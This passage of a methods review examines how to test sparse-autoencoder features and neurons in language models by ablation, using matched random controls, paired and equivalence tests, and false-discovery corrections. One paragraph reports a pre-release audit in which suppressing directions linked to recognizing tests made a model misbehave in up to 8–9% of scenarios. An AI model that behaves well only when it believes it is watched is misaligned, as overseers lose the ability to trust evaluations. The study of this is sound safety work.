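A large number of influential features is no better as evidence that the result belongs to the model. When *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* replaced a trained encoder with a random projection, the number of features above its effect threshold rose about ninefold. Interpretable labels don't settle the question either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, automatic descriptions of soft-frozen features were almost as accurate as those of trained ones (0.88 against 0.90). The paper presents its results as a criticism of current tests and doesn't conclude that SAEs have failed.

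A researcher can repeat an ablation using features chosen by the same procedure from a random SAE. If their effects are equally large and specific, the original result is weak evidence about what the SAE learned. Li ran a similar control with random directions, which did not reproduce the effect at all. Random features may thus be able to push a model towards a chosen answer but unable to reproduce the effect of removing a particular trained feature.

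### Artefacts or different ways to divide a computation

A feature that doesn't recur in another SAE may be an artefact. In that case, the SAE happened to learn a direction that reduced its training loss but corresponds to no unit in the model, and the ablation measures the effect of removing an arbitrary vector.

A feature in one SAE may be missing from the other because the two SAEs divide the same computation in different but valid ways. Suppose the activation vector is (2, 2) and the output is the sum of its coordinates. SAE A has features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). SAE B has features with directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and only the first is active on this vector. Both SAEs reconstruct the vector exactly.

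| Features removed | Vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Feature 1 of SAE A | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Feature 1 of SAE B | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Feature 2 of SAE B | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Both features of either SAE | (0, 0) | 0 |

Each feature accounts for half the output in SAE A, while in SAE B one feature accounts for all of it and the other for none. Sparsity is no basis for choosing between them, because B needs fewer active features for (2, 2) and A needs fewer for (2, 0). Ablation gives the same result in both SAEs only when it removes the whole group.

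If two SAEs divide the same computation differently, a combination of features from one should often reproduce the effect of removing a feature from the other. Li tested this on pairs with poorly matching directions, using a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE. In each setting, at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 such pairs passed. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which one SAE has split a feature that the other left whole.

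It doesn't rule out more complicated versions. Each weighted sum used the same weights on every token, so it could fail if the two SAEs divide the computation differently on different inputs. Li also cites Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that groups of directions recur across seeds even when single features do not. The evidence so far probably favours a mixture, in which some features recur, some are one of several possible ways to divide the computation, and some are accidents of training. Nobody has measured the proportions for features in language models.

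Under either explanation, a result that recurs with another seed is better evidence about the model. But recurrence isn't proof, because SAEs trained with the same objective can have the same flaw. The sparsity penalty encourages absorption in every run, so five SAEs might all have a "begins with S" feature that doesn't activate on "snake". If a result appears in only one SAE, the researcher can still report the effect of subtracting that feature's vector, but should attribute the feature to the SAE, not the model.

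### Neurons as the unit

Researchers could avoid the choice between SAEs by ablating the model's own neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe how an MLP neuron writes to the residual stream: it adds its activation times one fixed vector. If neuron j has activation aⱼ and output vector wⱼ, the output of an MLP layer is therefore

m = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

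plus a constant in models that have one. This sum is exact. There is no reconstruction error that could conceal part of a concept, and the replacement edit and the error-preserving edit are identical. Two researchers who study the same model also study the same neurons.

An exact sum is not enough to make a unit meaningful, since both SAEs in the last table were exact too. The better argument for neurons is that the network applies its nonlinear function to each one separately, so the division into neurons is part of the network's own computation. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is why circuits built from neuron activations are so much smaller than circuits built from the MLP's final output.

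Several works from late 2026 dispute the old objection that most neurons respond to unrelated things. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and its figures preliminary, and the figures depend on what counts as one job.

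The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports an ablation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that activates only some of its MLP blocks (called experts) on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that zero is a fairly safe replacement for a weak activation, and that most of a neuron's influence comes from the tokens on which it is strongly active. It doesn't mean that 92% of the neurons are inert, because a neuron that is weak on one token can be strong on another.

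That result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons in total, so it still needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Exact units may therefore still leave a researcher with very many candidates to ablate.

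Labels for neurons can also be misleading. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the Gospel of John. An automatic description based on the text that activates the neuron doesn't mention John. A researcher relying on it would probably look for the effect of an ablation in the wrong place. Across the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

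Redundancy also remains a problem. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally relate to the fact. A null result from removing one neuron is therefore as ambiguous as one from removing one SAE feature. The exact sum also covers only the output of an MLP layer. The residual stream contains attention output too, so a concept that attention has copied from an earlier token may have no neuron at the layer where the researcher looks for it.

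## Controls and statistics for calling a feature essential or inert

A researcher who removes a feature or neuron needs to compare the result with the effect of removing something else in the same way. If accuracy falls by six points, the unit may matter to the task, or any disturbance to that layer may cause the same drop. If accuracy stays the same, the unit may be inert, or the test may have used too few questions to detect a change.

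### Matched random features

The most useful comparison is to remove other features from the same SAE, which tests whether removing any similar features would have had the same effect. The comparison features have to match the original ones in number, layer, frequency and strength, and be removed at the same tokens.

When choosing a control feature, it is easy to overlook how often features are active. Suppose the tested feature is active on 20 of a prompt's 50 tokens, while a typical feature in the same SAE is active on one token in a thousand. Removing the typical feature changes nothing on about 95% of 50-token prompts, so almost any frequently active feature would look important by comparison.

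A control for ablating a set of features should match the length of the total vector subtracted, not just the average activation, because the features' contributions can reinforce or cancel each other. Two contributions of length 1 add up to a vector of length 1.73 if their cosine similarity is 0.5, but only length 1 if it is −0.5.

The LessWrong post *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* includes a simple random control in its study of induction, in which a model copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same text. Removing the 5 SAE features most related to induction lowered copying accuracy by 2.6 points, and removing the top 50 lowered it by 10.1. Removing random sets of 50 lowered it by less than 1 point. The top 50 clearly matter more than a random 50, but how strong this is as evidence about induction depends on how active the random features were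 on the same prompts.

### Controls for other explanations

To test whether any change of the same size would have affected the output, the researcher subtracts a random vector at the same tokens, with the same length as the change made by the ablation. Random vectors with the covariance of real activations make a fairer comparison than uniformly random ones, for the reason Lee and Heimersheim gave for reconstruction errors.

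Deleting the same number of random directions as a control does not match the size of the edit. Deleting a random direction usually subtracts less, because the network's state tends to vary less along it. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, the researchers trained linear probes that detected broken Sudoku rules with about 88% accuracy. Deleting the part of the state along a probe's direction had about as small an effect as deleting random directions. The difference in edit size should have made the probe directions look more important, so it slightly strengthens this null result.

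Unrelated tasks test for general damage. If removing a "French" feature harms arithmetic as much as French, the feature's label explains little. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) turns this comparison into a score for each feature:

S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / SE

Here ΔL_C is how much the ablation raises the model's prediction loss at positions associated with the feature's concept, ΔL_other is the rise at all other positions, and SE is the standard error of the difference. If the loss rises by 0.05 at the concept positions and 0.01 at the others, with a standard error of 0.01, the score is 4. If the loss rises by the same amount at all positions, the score is 0, no matter how large the rise is.

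The researchers trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and took from each SAE the 150 features most strongly associated with a particular next token. They counted a feature as supported if S was above 1.96 and the loss on its token rose. Of the 405 features they could pair with an equally active control, 45% passed, against 0.5% of the controls. The association was therefore informative, but it did not predict a specific effect for more than half of the features. The pass rate ranged from 24% in one layer to 58% in another.

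Repeating the ablation with a different replacement value tests whether the effect comes from the inserted value rather than the feature's absence. Repeating it with a second SAE tests whether the result depends on how one SAE happened to divide the activation vectors.

When removing a feature changes nothing, activating it on text where it is absent can still show that its direction influences the output. This happened with the features stored in opposite directions in Bal's toy network, where steering changed the intended output 143 to 310 times as much as the other outputs. The researcher should use a strength that occurs on real text and also activate matched random features for comparison, because a strong enough push along almost any direction will change something.

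A null result also needs a positive control, an edit with a known effect. If removing a feature with a known role also appears to change nothing on the same prompts, the test isn't sensitive enough to show that any feature is inert.

### Nine features in an in-context task

Hoang and colleagues give a clear example of a feature set that matters more than its controls. In their "Word Content" task, each prompt gives arbitrary rules, such as answering "our" if a list contains both "names" and "drop". The prompt then lists words that include one of the trigger pairs, and Gemma-2-2B has to produce the matching answer. The researchers looked for features that were active at the last token on at least 90% of examples and found nine in the TopK SAE.

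Removing all nine features at the last token, while keeping the reconstruction error, cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing random sets of nine features with similar frequency and strength left an average accuracy of 93.6% across 20 sets, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points.

The starting accuracy was 100% because the researchers kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. On such prompts an edit can lower accuracy but never raise it, so even irrelevant damage looks like an effect. Judging by the random sets, this could explain about 6 points of the 82-point drop. The standard deviation across the random sets was 4.0, so none of the 20 sets can have fallen more than about 17 points below their average, and every one left accuracy above 76%.

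The controls matter more when the effect is small. On a copying task, accuracy was 95.7% after removing five features from the ReLU SAE and 98.3% after removing random sets of similar features. Without the random sets, a reader would attribute a 4.3-point loss to the five features, but removing similar features at random also lowers accuracy by 1.7 points.

This is strong evidence that the nine Word Content features jointly matter more than similar sets, but it doesn't show what they do. They are active on nearly every prompt, whatever the right answer is, so they may carry something general that the task depends on rather than the answer itself.

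### Fifty features in a reasoning network

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* reports the opposite pattern. It studies a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly refining two internal states. The researchers ranked SAE features by activation strength, set the top 50 to zero, and compared the damage with that from zeroing 50 random features. The changes below are in percentage points.

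| Task | Measure | Top 50 removed | Random 50 removed | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Correct cells | −3.63 | −3.42 | 0.22 |
| Mazes | Valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 | 0.18 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles) | Correct colours | +1.27 | +1.28 | 0.94 |

The test detected no advantage in choosing 50 features by activation strength over choosing them at random. Removing only the top 16 suggested a difference, as it lowered the Sudoku score by 3.08 points, compared with 2.13 for 16 random features (p = 0.0003). With 32 and 64 features, the difference was not significant, and random sets did slightly more damage.

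The researchers replaced the network's internal state with the edited reconstruction, without restoring the reconstruction error, and compared the result with the untouched network. Both columns of the table therefore include the damage from reconstruction. That damage may explain the results, which the researchers take as evidence that the network's computation is spread across its internal state.

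The random sets also contained very few active features. Of the SAE's 2,048 features, 704 were never active and 1,095 were active less than 0.1% of the time. A random set of 50 would contain about six features active more often than that. If removing about six such features does as much damage as removing the 50 strongest, most of the damage probably comes from the reconstruction.

Two other results fit this explanation. In a version of the network trained with a fuller method of computing gradients, removing the top set of features lowered performance by 29.64 points, and removing the random set lowered it by 29.63. In the original network, removing either set of 32 features lowered performance by about 12 points, but removing 50 lowered it by less than 4, so the loss did not consistently grow with the number of features removed. Running the network on the reconstruction with no features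 removed would show how much of the loss comes from removing the features. Until someone does that, the study is good evidence against ranking features by activation strength in this network, but weak evidence about how the network distributes its computation.

### Controls filtered by their outcome

A random control shows how often similar features have an effect, unless the researcher uses that effect to decide which random features to keep.

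Suppose removing any feature of a certain frequency and strength has a 30% chance of noticeably lowering accuracy. A researcher removes 100 such features that correlate with errors, one at a time, and accuracy drops in 30 cases. Removing 100 random features of the same frequency and strength would also lower accuracy in about 30 cases, so the correlation with errors doesn't help predict which features matter. But if the researcher first discards every random feature whose removal lowers accuracy, in order to have "clean" controls, the comparison becomes 30 against 0, and this apparently overwhelming difference is due entirely to the filtering.

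The comparison is also unfair if the researcher discards random control sets because ablating them "broke the model", or draws controls only from features already labelled inert. It is fair to filter controls by frequency, strength or layer, which don't depend on the result of the ablation, but not by a gradient estimate of the effect, which predicts that result.

Selecting the features of interest by their measured effects causes a similar bias. If 1,000 features have no effect and each is measured with a standard error of 1 point, the largest apparent effect will typically be a little over 3 points. The feature with that effect will look important when compared with an average random feature on the same prompts, but its expected effect on new prompts is zero.

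The remedy is to choose features on one set of examples and test them on another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses 60% of its data to train the SAEs, 20% to interpret the features and 20% to test ablations. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) also sets its rules for discovery, validation, matching and the final verdict in advance, which prevents researchers from adjusting the controls after seeing the results.

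### Random features in a pre-release audit

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a safety audit that compared chosen directions with random features. The researchers asked whether the model behaved well partly because it recognized that it was being tested. At every token, they pushed its activations against ten SAE features and four other directions related to tests, fiction or fake content. The controls were ten random SAE features scaled to the same length. In 100 scenarios that offered a chance of misconduct, the unedited model never misbehaved. Suppressing some of the chosen directions raised the rate to at most 8–9%, while suppressing the random features produced no misconduct and a smaller drop in mentions of being tested. This counts against the explanation that any push of that strength causes misconduct. However, the researchers did not report matching the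 controls for activation frequency, and they tuned the strength by hand to make the effects as visible as possible without garbling the output. They also could not rule out that some of the directions mixed recognition of tests with ethical behaviour.

### Paired tests

An ablation study gives two answers to every question, one from the normal model and one from the edited model. A paired test compares the two answers question by question, so it can detect much smaller effects than a comparison of two accuracy scores.

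Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 70% to 68%. If the two scores came from different sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.1 points, so a fall of 2 points could easily be chance (p = 0.33). But suppose the ablation changed 24 answers from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. McNemar's test ignores the 972 questions on which nothing changed and calculates

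z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction. Here z = 20/√28 = 3.8, which gives a p-value of about 0.0002.

A tiny McNemar p-value shows only that the edited model differs from the normal one. Hoang and colleagues report McNemar p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for all their chosen sets. Their published p-values for the random sets match a test of whether those sets score below 100%, so ablating random features also reliably lowered performance. Neither p-value compares the chosen features with the random ones.

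For that comparison, the relevant variation is between random sets, not between questions. A simple test ranks the chosen set among its controls. If it does more damage than all 20 random sets, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, because a set with no special role would rank first that often. With 20 controls, the p-value can't be smaller than this, however large the effect. A p-value of 0.001 would take 999 random sets. In the Word Content experiment, the gap between 18.4% and the worst possible random set is more convincing than any of these p-values.

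### Testing thousands of features

If a researcher tests 10,000 features that have no effect and accepts every p-value below 0.05, about 500 will appear to have an effect. If the researcher also tests 100 features with real effects and detects them all, 83% of the apparent discoveries will be false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that this problem remains when researchers use interventions instead of correlations.

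The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 10,000 features, a p-value would have to be below 0.000005. This limits the chance of even one false discovery to 5%, but it misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

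p(k) ≤ kα / K

where K is the number of features tested and α is the target rate. The researcher then accepts the first k features. If K is 10,000, α is 0.05 and k is 100, the threshold is 0.0005.

Matched controls help check such calculations. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, the controls had a very low pass rate, which suggests that few of the chosen features passed by chance, whatever the theoretical error rate.

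Correcting for multiple comparisons sets a stricter threshold for counting a feature as having an effect. If a study calls every feature that misses this threshold inert, the correction increases the number of features called inert without adding any evidence about them.

### A bound for a null result

A non-significant ablation result is compatible with no effect, but it may also be compatible with a large one, especially if the sample is small. To call a feature inert, a researcher needs evidence that any effect is smaller than a stated bound.

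Suppose a test has 7,021 questions and an ablation changes 1% of the answers, about 70, with equal numbers in each direction. Accuracy doesn't change. The standard error is

√(b + c) / n = √70 / 7,021 ≈ 0.12 percentage points

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 0.23 points. The data therefore exclude a change of one point but not a change of 0.2 points.

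A researcher can use an equivalence test to decide whether to call a feature inert. The researcher chooses a bound, such as 0.5 points, and then tests two hypotheses: that the ablation lowers accuracy by at least 0.5 points, and that it raises accuracy by at least 0.5 points. Rejecting both at the 5% level shows that the effect lies within the bound. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.5 and +0.5 points. The three results below are invented.

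| Questions | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change (points) | p-value for "no effect" | 90% interval | Within 0.5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,021 | 35 | 35 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 | Yes |
| 7,021 | 45 | 25 | −0.28 | 0.02 | −0.48 to −0.09 | Yes |
| 300 | 2 | 1 | −0.33 | 0.56 | −1.28 to 0.62 | No |

In the second row, the feature has a statistically significant effect that is nonetheless smaller than the bound. In the third, the effect is not significant, but the test is far too small to call the feature inert. A study that relied on significance alone would get both wrong. (With only three changed answers the interval is rough, but a more exact method would not rescue the verdict.)

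The choice of equivalence bound depends on the claim. An effect of 0.2 points is trivial if the question is whether one feature controls a model's accuracy, but a hundred such features could together account for 20 points if their effects add up. Researchers should therefore choose the bound before seeing the results and report it with the verdict. If a study tests thousands of features for inertness, it also needs to correct the equivalence tests for multiple comparisons.

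Readers can often work out a confidence interval that a paper doesn't report. In the maze experiment above, the top 50 features did 0.36 points less damage than the random 50, with a p-value of 0.18. That p-value corresponds to a difference of about 1.34 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.27 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.9 points less damage to 0.2 points more. The paper calls the two sets equivalent based on the p-value. The interval supports this if differences of up to one point are too small to matter, but not if only differences of up to half a point are.

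### Tests that allow early stopping

Ablations on large models take a lot of compute, so researchers may look at the results as they arrive and stop when the effect seems clear. Ordinary p-values and confidence intervals aren't valid when researchers do this. If a researcher checks five times at equal intervals and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

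*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, ICML 2026) proposes a test that remains valid no matter when the researcher stops collecting data. For each feature, the test accumulates evidence from paired ablations in an e-process, which is like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the feature has no effect. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or worse for the gambler, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20.

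In a simplified version, the researcher removes the feature and a matched control separately on each prompt and records which removal does more damage. If the feature has no special role, each outcome is equally likely. The gambler bets a fifth of the winnings on the feature each time, which multiplies them by 1.2 if removing the feature does more damage and by 0.8 if it does less. After 24 wins and 6 losses, the winnings are 1.2²⁴ × 0.8⁶, or about 21. The researcher can stop there and reject the hypothesis at the 5% level, or continue without having to correct for checking the result early.

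To test many features, Khera uses e-BH. It sorts the features' e-values, which are the winnings at the time of stopping, from largest to smallest. If K features are tested, it accepts the top k, where k is the largest number for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(kα). This keeps the false discovery rate at or below α even if the features' results depend on one another in unknown ways. The usual guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, which is hard to justify for features with overlapping directions tested on the same prompts.

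Khera tested 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small on sentences like the "Mary and Tom" example. With α at 0.05, the procedure accepted six. By the formula, each must have had an e-value of at least 89/(6 × 0.05), or about 297. Five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task. In ten runs on artificial data with known answers, the procedure accepted no false features, and it found features with large effects more readily than those with small effects.

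The comparison method, Model-X knockoffs, accepted none of the 89 features. Knockoffs are synthetic copies that preserve the correlations between features but carry no extra information about the outcome. The method accepts a feature only if it predicts the outcome better than its copy. Khera generated the copies from a Gaussian distribution, which fits sparse activations badly because they are mostly zero. The failure may be due more to this poor fit than to a weakness of knockoffs in general.

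Khera's test limits false claims that a feature has an effect. It does not limit missed effects, so it does not show that the 83 features it did not accept are inert. It also can't correct a flawed ablation. If removing a feature changes the output through a dormant route, the evidence will accumulate just as quickly. Although Khera calls the criterion "causal necessity", the test establishes only that there is an effect.

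*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a method that could also support null results. It produces a sequence of confidence intervals that are jointly valid throughout an experiment, even if the researcher steers the sampling towards suspected failures. The researcher could keep testing until the interval either lies entirely within the bound for inertness or excludes zero. Asiaee shows that some apparent differences between interpretability methods on MNIST digit models and GPT-2 small lack statistical support. A version that adapts to the variance of the data reduced the testing needed to reach a verdict by a factor of 10 to 30.

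### Three verdicts

In the neutrino study, a feature counts as causal only if its effect is large enough, exceeds the effects of matched controls and is specific to the concept. These are sensible conditions for calling a feature causal, but a feature that fails them isn't necessarily inert, because the experiment may have failed to detect its role. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a targeted edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence of a role in the model's mechanism. For stronger evidence, they ask for controls for reconstruction error and tests of alternative pathways.

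The table gives the minimum evidence for three verdicts. If a researcher removes a set of features together, the verdict applies to the set. A result that meets none of the three standards is inconclusive.

| Verdict | Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes | Removing the feature changes a stated output. | A paired effect on new prompts, measured against the right baseline; a larger effect than matched features and random directions usually have; correction for the number of features tested. |
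| Essential | Removing the feature damages a stated behaviour more than suitable controls do. | Everything required for "contributes", plus a loss in the behaviour itself above a size fixed in advance; much less damage to unrelated tasks; the same result with a second replacement value and, if the claim is about the model, a second SAE. |
| Inert under this test | Removing the feature has no effect larger than a stated bound. | Proof that the feature was active on the edited tokens; a confidence interval wholly within a bound fixed in advance, on a sensitive measure such as the logit gap; a positive control that the test detects; checks for a remainder in the error and for backups; no specific effect when the feature is activated where it is absent. |

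## A worked case: features for uncertainty and error in two language models

In April 2026, Patel and colleagues published an ablation study testing whether a language model's uncertainty and its mistakes come from the same features. The two may have separate causes, since a model can be unsure but right, or confident but wrong. They called some features essential and others inert.

### Four groups of answers and three classes of feature

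The study tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on many subjects. It measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's output, which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when the options are equally likely. Answers with entropy below a threshold counted as confident, and the rest as uncertain. The study divided each of these groups into right and wrong answers, which gave four groups in total.

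Patel and colleagues then looked for SAE features whose activation differed between the groups with a p-value below 0.05. "Pure uncertainty" features differed only between confident and uncertain answers, "pure incorrectness" features differed only between right and wrong answers, and "confounded" features differed in both comparisons. To suppress a feature, they subtracted its contribution at the last token of the prompt and kept the reconstruction error.

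| Class | Main result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | Removing one feature lowered accuracy by 10.21 points. | Essential |
| Pure incorrectness | Removal made almost no difference for 68% of the 137 features tested in Llama. | Inert |
| Confounded | Removing 55 features together in Llama raised accuracy from 61.91% to 63.01% and cut entropy from 0.824 to 0.205. | Harmful |

The 55 features came from a list of 102. A feature passed the screen if removing it preserved accuracy and reduced entropy. In Gemma, the researchers found 934 confounded features, narrowed them to 198 by taking at most five per layer, and kept 39 of those. Removing those 39 raised accuracy from 67.65% to 67.85% and cut entropy from 0.529 to 0.278.

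### Strengths of the study

Patel and colleagues measured the main gains on 7,021 questions that they had not used to find the features, so the gains are not just a product of selection. They also applied the same features to other datasets. Features found on MMLU raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge (school science) and RACE (reading comprehension), and features found on RACE raised it on MMLU. All six combinations of model and dataset showed a gain, from 0.16 to 0.81 points. This consistency is encouraging, although the six results are not independent, because the same features appear in more than one of them.

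A classifier using just three confounded features from layer 18 of Llama predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.787, a result that doesn't depend on any causal claim. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. If Llama answered only when this classifier gave it at least a 60% chance of being right, it answered 53% of the questions and got 81% of those right. Output entropy predicted correctness slightly better, at 0.805, but it is available only after the model has finished running.

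The paper also acknowledges that features with no effect on multiple-choice questions may matter when a model reasons in steps or writes freely, that other SAEs could give different classes, and that its thousands of significance tests were not corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Two controls

To check for reconstruction error, Patel and colleagues ran the model with the SAE attached and no feature suppressed. An error-preserving edit does not change the activation vector in that case, so this control could only have detected a software bug.

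The random control is more useful, but only for the confounded features. The researchers removed as many random features from each layer as the confounded set contained, after applying the same screen to them. Accuracy was 61.96% and entropy 0.818, almost the same as in the normal run. Because both sets passed the screen, the screen alone can't explain why the confounded set did better. Filtering a control by its outcome is reasonable here, since the researchers filtered the features of interest the same way.

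The same filter makes the control useless for testing the claim that uncertainty features are essential. Testing that claim requires knowing how much damage removing an ordinary feature does, and the filter excluded the random features that did damage. The study also reports no matching on activation frequency or strength, so ablating the random set may have subtracted almost nothing at the last token. The random set's effect on entropy was about 1% of the confounded set's.

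An October 2026 study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggests how much frequency can matter. They looked for features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two smaller models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B. For comparison, they adapted HalluSAE, a method that favours features that point towards particular answers. Its features were active on a median of 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for random active features. Editing the HalluSAE features at the last token moved the logit gap between the right answer and the strongest wrong one about seven times as far, but didn't reliably correct more errors. Part of that difference comes from the features' directions, but a set of frequently active features can shift the logit gap a lot even if none of them is specific to errors.

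### Are the uncertainty features essential?

A loss of 10.21 points is probably too large to be noise. But it comes from removing the single most damaging feature, while the label covers a whole class. If removing one in a hundred strongly active features lowers the score by ten points, a search through a few hundred uncertainty features would find some that do so, whatever they represent. The relevant test compares the full range of effects in the class with the range among matched features.

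Removing a feature may also stop the model from doing the task at all. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that was active more often before correct programs than before faulty ones. They edited the model's weights so that no layer could write in the feature's direction, and 83.6% of the previously correct programs failed. The same edit with a control feature broke 19.0%. After the edit, the model often wrote only comments or nothing, which is consistent with their conclusion that the direction is necessary for generating code. The result is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents correctness. Similarly, an "uncertainty" feature at the last token of a multiple-choice prompt could help the model to answer with a letter at all.

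*Decodability is Not Causality* includes some checks for this kind of damage. Gemma still answered "True" or "False" every time after the most influential features were removed. The edit removed 5.7% of the residual stream's length on average and shifted the output distribution by a KL divergence of 0.11. Patel and colleagues give no comparable figures for the feature whose removal caused the ten-point drop.

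Answers are also easiest to change on uncertain questions, because the logit gap between the top two options is small. Ablating a feature that is active mainly on these questions will therefore change more answers than ablating an equally influential feature that is active mainly on questions the model answers confidently. Measuring the logit gap instead of accuracy would remove this advantage.

In the paper, the difference in activation between confident and uncertain answers exceeded six standard deviations for some uncertainty features, while the other two classes of features stayed below 0.8. Two bell curves that far apart hardly overlap, which is odd for groups split by a threshold, because questions just above and just below it should look much alike. Some of these features may vary very little within each group, which would make even a small difference in activation large when measured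 in standard deviations.

### Are the incorrectness features inert?

About 93 of the 137 features tested in Llama showed a near-zero change, but about 44 didn't, so the label "inert" doesn't fit the whole class even by the study's own measure. The study sets no bound on the size of the effect for those 93, so a reader can't tell how large an effect it might have missed.

Accuracy is also a poor measure for features of this kind. Suppose removing a feature changes 40 answers, 30 that were wrong and 10 that were right. If each wrong answer changes at random to one of the other three options, a third of them become right. The model then gains 10 right answers and loses 10, so its accuracy stays the same. Features that are more active on wrong answers are more likely than others to produce this balance. Patel and colleagues also found no measurable change in entropy, which makes a hidden effect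 less likely but doesn't rule it out, because probability can move from one option to another without changing the entropy.

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) interpreted a similar null result differently. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, they removed, one at a time, 300 SAE features chosen partly for their correlation with correctness. The average change in calibration error, the gap between a model's stated probabilities and its actual success rate, was about 0.01 percentage points. They concluded that information about correctness is spread over many features, each with a tiny effect.

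Their evidence for that reading is incomplete. They cite a probe trained on the whole activation vector, which raised accuracy by about 10% on average. But the probe changed the answer probabilities after the model had produced them, so its success shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. They also ran their ablations on the SAE's reconstruction and left out the reconstruction error. Removing one feature at a time can't distinguish features that do nothing from features that each have a small effect. Removing all 93 together and comparing the result with that of removing matched sets of 93 would be much more informative.

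The edit's position may matter as much. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that editing their error-related features at the last token changed the logit gap by 0.154, less than the 0.237 from editing random active features. At the tokens of the question and answer options, the error-related features had the larger effect, 0.187 compared with 0.146. Editing them there also corrected more wrong answers, though only 0.19% of them, compared with 0.06% for the random features. These figures combine ablation with steering, and the controls were not closely matched. Still, researchers who tested only the last token would have concluded that these features were unusually weak, the opposite of what they would have concluded from the question and options alone.

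It is also uncertain whether the inert features track errors. Without a correction for multiple tests, an unknown share of them will have passed by chance, and removing those would naturally have no effect. Classifiers trained on the pure incorrectness features stayed close to chance on held-out questions. The paper says the model has features that "reliably track prediction errors", but it also describes the pure incorrectness features as carrying only faint traces of correctness.

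Membership of the class is also unstable. Under a looser threshold, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept their class. This is a predictable weakness of the definition, because a feature counts as "pure" only if it shows no significant difference on the other axis, and a small change in the groups can make that difference significant. The confounded class, which requires a significant difference on both axes, was more stable.

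Rewording the questions might also change which features are active. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether features stayed active when they paraphrased the text. Common features nearly always stayed active, but rare ones did so 64.5% of the time when the SAE allowed 32 active features and 49.7% when it allowed 128, because a slight change in their score could push them out of the top k. The Llama SAEs in Patel and colleagues' study also use TopK, so a null result on one wording may not hold for another.

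Tahimic and Cheng also report a null result for an error-related feature, but it adds little support. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights fixed only 2.2% of faulty programs. The words this feature promoted most strongly were mainly variants of "eight", so it may have had little to do with errors.

### Are the confounded features harmful?

This claim has the best evidence of the three, since it rests on a joint removal, held-out questions and a control. But it applies only to the features that passed the screen, because not all features in the class are harmful. Of Llama's 102 confounded features, 43 failed the accuracy test, so removing them did harm. When Patel and colleagues screened for lower entropy alone, 86 features passed, and removing those lowered accuracy by 10.78 points.

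Llama's gain amounts to 77 more right answers out of 7,021. It would be significant at the 5% level in a paired test unless the edit changed more than about 1,540 answers (22%). The edit probably changed fewer than that, but confirming this requires the actual number. Gemma's gain is about 14 answers if the test set was the same size. It would be significant only if fewer than about 51 answers changed, which would be surprising for an edit that nearly halved the entropy.

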